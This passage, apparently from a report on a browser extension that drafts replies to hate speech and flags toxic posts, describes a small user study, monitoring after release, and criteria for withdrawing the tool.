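Ten people each answered three hateful comments without help, then the same three with the extension. Other participants rated the replies out of five. The average rating rose from 3.11 to 3.98 for empathy and from 3.29 to 3.60 for persuasiveness, but the raters agreed so little that these gains are doubtful. With the extension, writing took an average of 3.88 minutes instead of 2.52, or 54% longer, even though participants had already practised on the same comments.

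Some participants liked having their anger toned down. Others, especially members of the group under attack, disliked drafts that made them sound understanding towards someone who hated them. One objected to the phrase "I understand where you're coming from" because it wasn't true. Nobody posted a reply, so the study can't show whether the drafts would calm a discussion or help the people under attack. It does show that a tool can draft replies to hate speech without restricting what anyone else can read.

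### What to watch after release

After release, the developer should rerun the test set every time the model changes, and weekly if the browser updates the model in the background. A fixed set can't include slurs that emerge later, so the developer also needs a few hundred new posts each month, both flagged and unflagged, and people from the affected communities to read them.

Clicks are a weaker signal because a reader may uncover a blurred post out of curiosity rather than because they suspect a mistake. But if readers uncover posts in one dialect three times as often as posts in other dialects, somebody should read those posts. User reports can point to problems in the same way, but developers shouldn't retrain the model on them without checking them first.

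Testing should cover a detector's effect on its users as well as its accuracy. One experiment found that hiding toxic posts made people more anxious and depressed, so a short questionnaire about both symptoms at installation and again after six weeks would be worthwhile. Without a control group, the results can't prove that the tool did harm, but they could justify a controlled trial.

### When to withdraw the tool

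Developers have no agreed standard for this. They should write down their limits before release, because after a year of work almost any result can look tolerable. These findings seem serious enough:

- The tool wrongly flags more than 1% of one group's harmless messages, at least twice the rate for everyone else, and neither retraining nor a new threshold fixes it.
- It flags most accounts of racism in the test set. A bias detector that does this silences the people it is supposed to protect.
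- Most of its flags are wrong, and it bans people or sends reports automatically. Switching to labels might be enough here.
- A controlled trial finds that the people who use it are worse off.
- Someone has used its access to web pages for another purpose, or the developer can no longer maintain it.

The 1% and factor-of-two limits are judgements, and a tool that only adds a small label could reasonably have looser limits than one that deletes messages. Removing an extension from the store may leave it running on the computers of people who already have it, so a developer who withdraws one should release a final update that stops it from hiding posts and tells users why.
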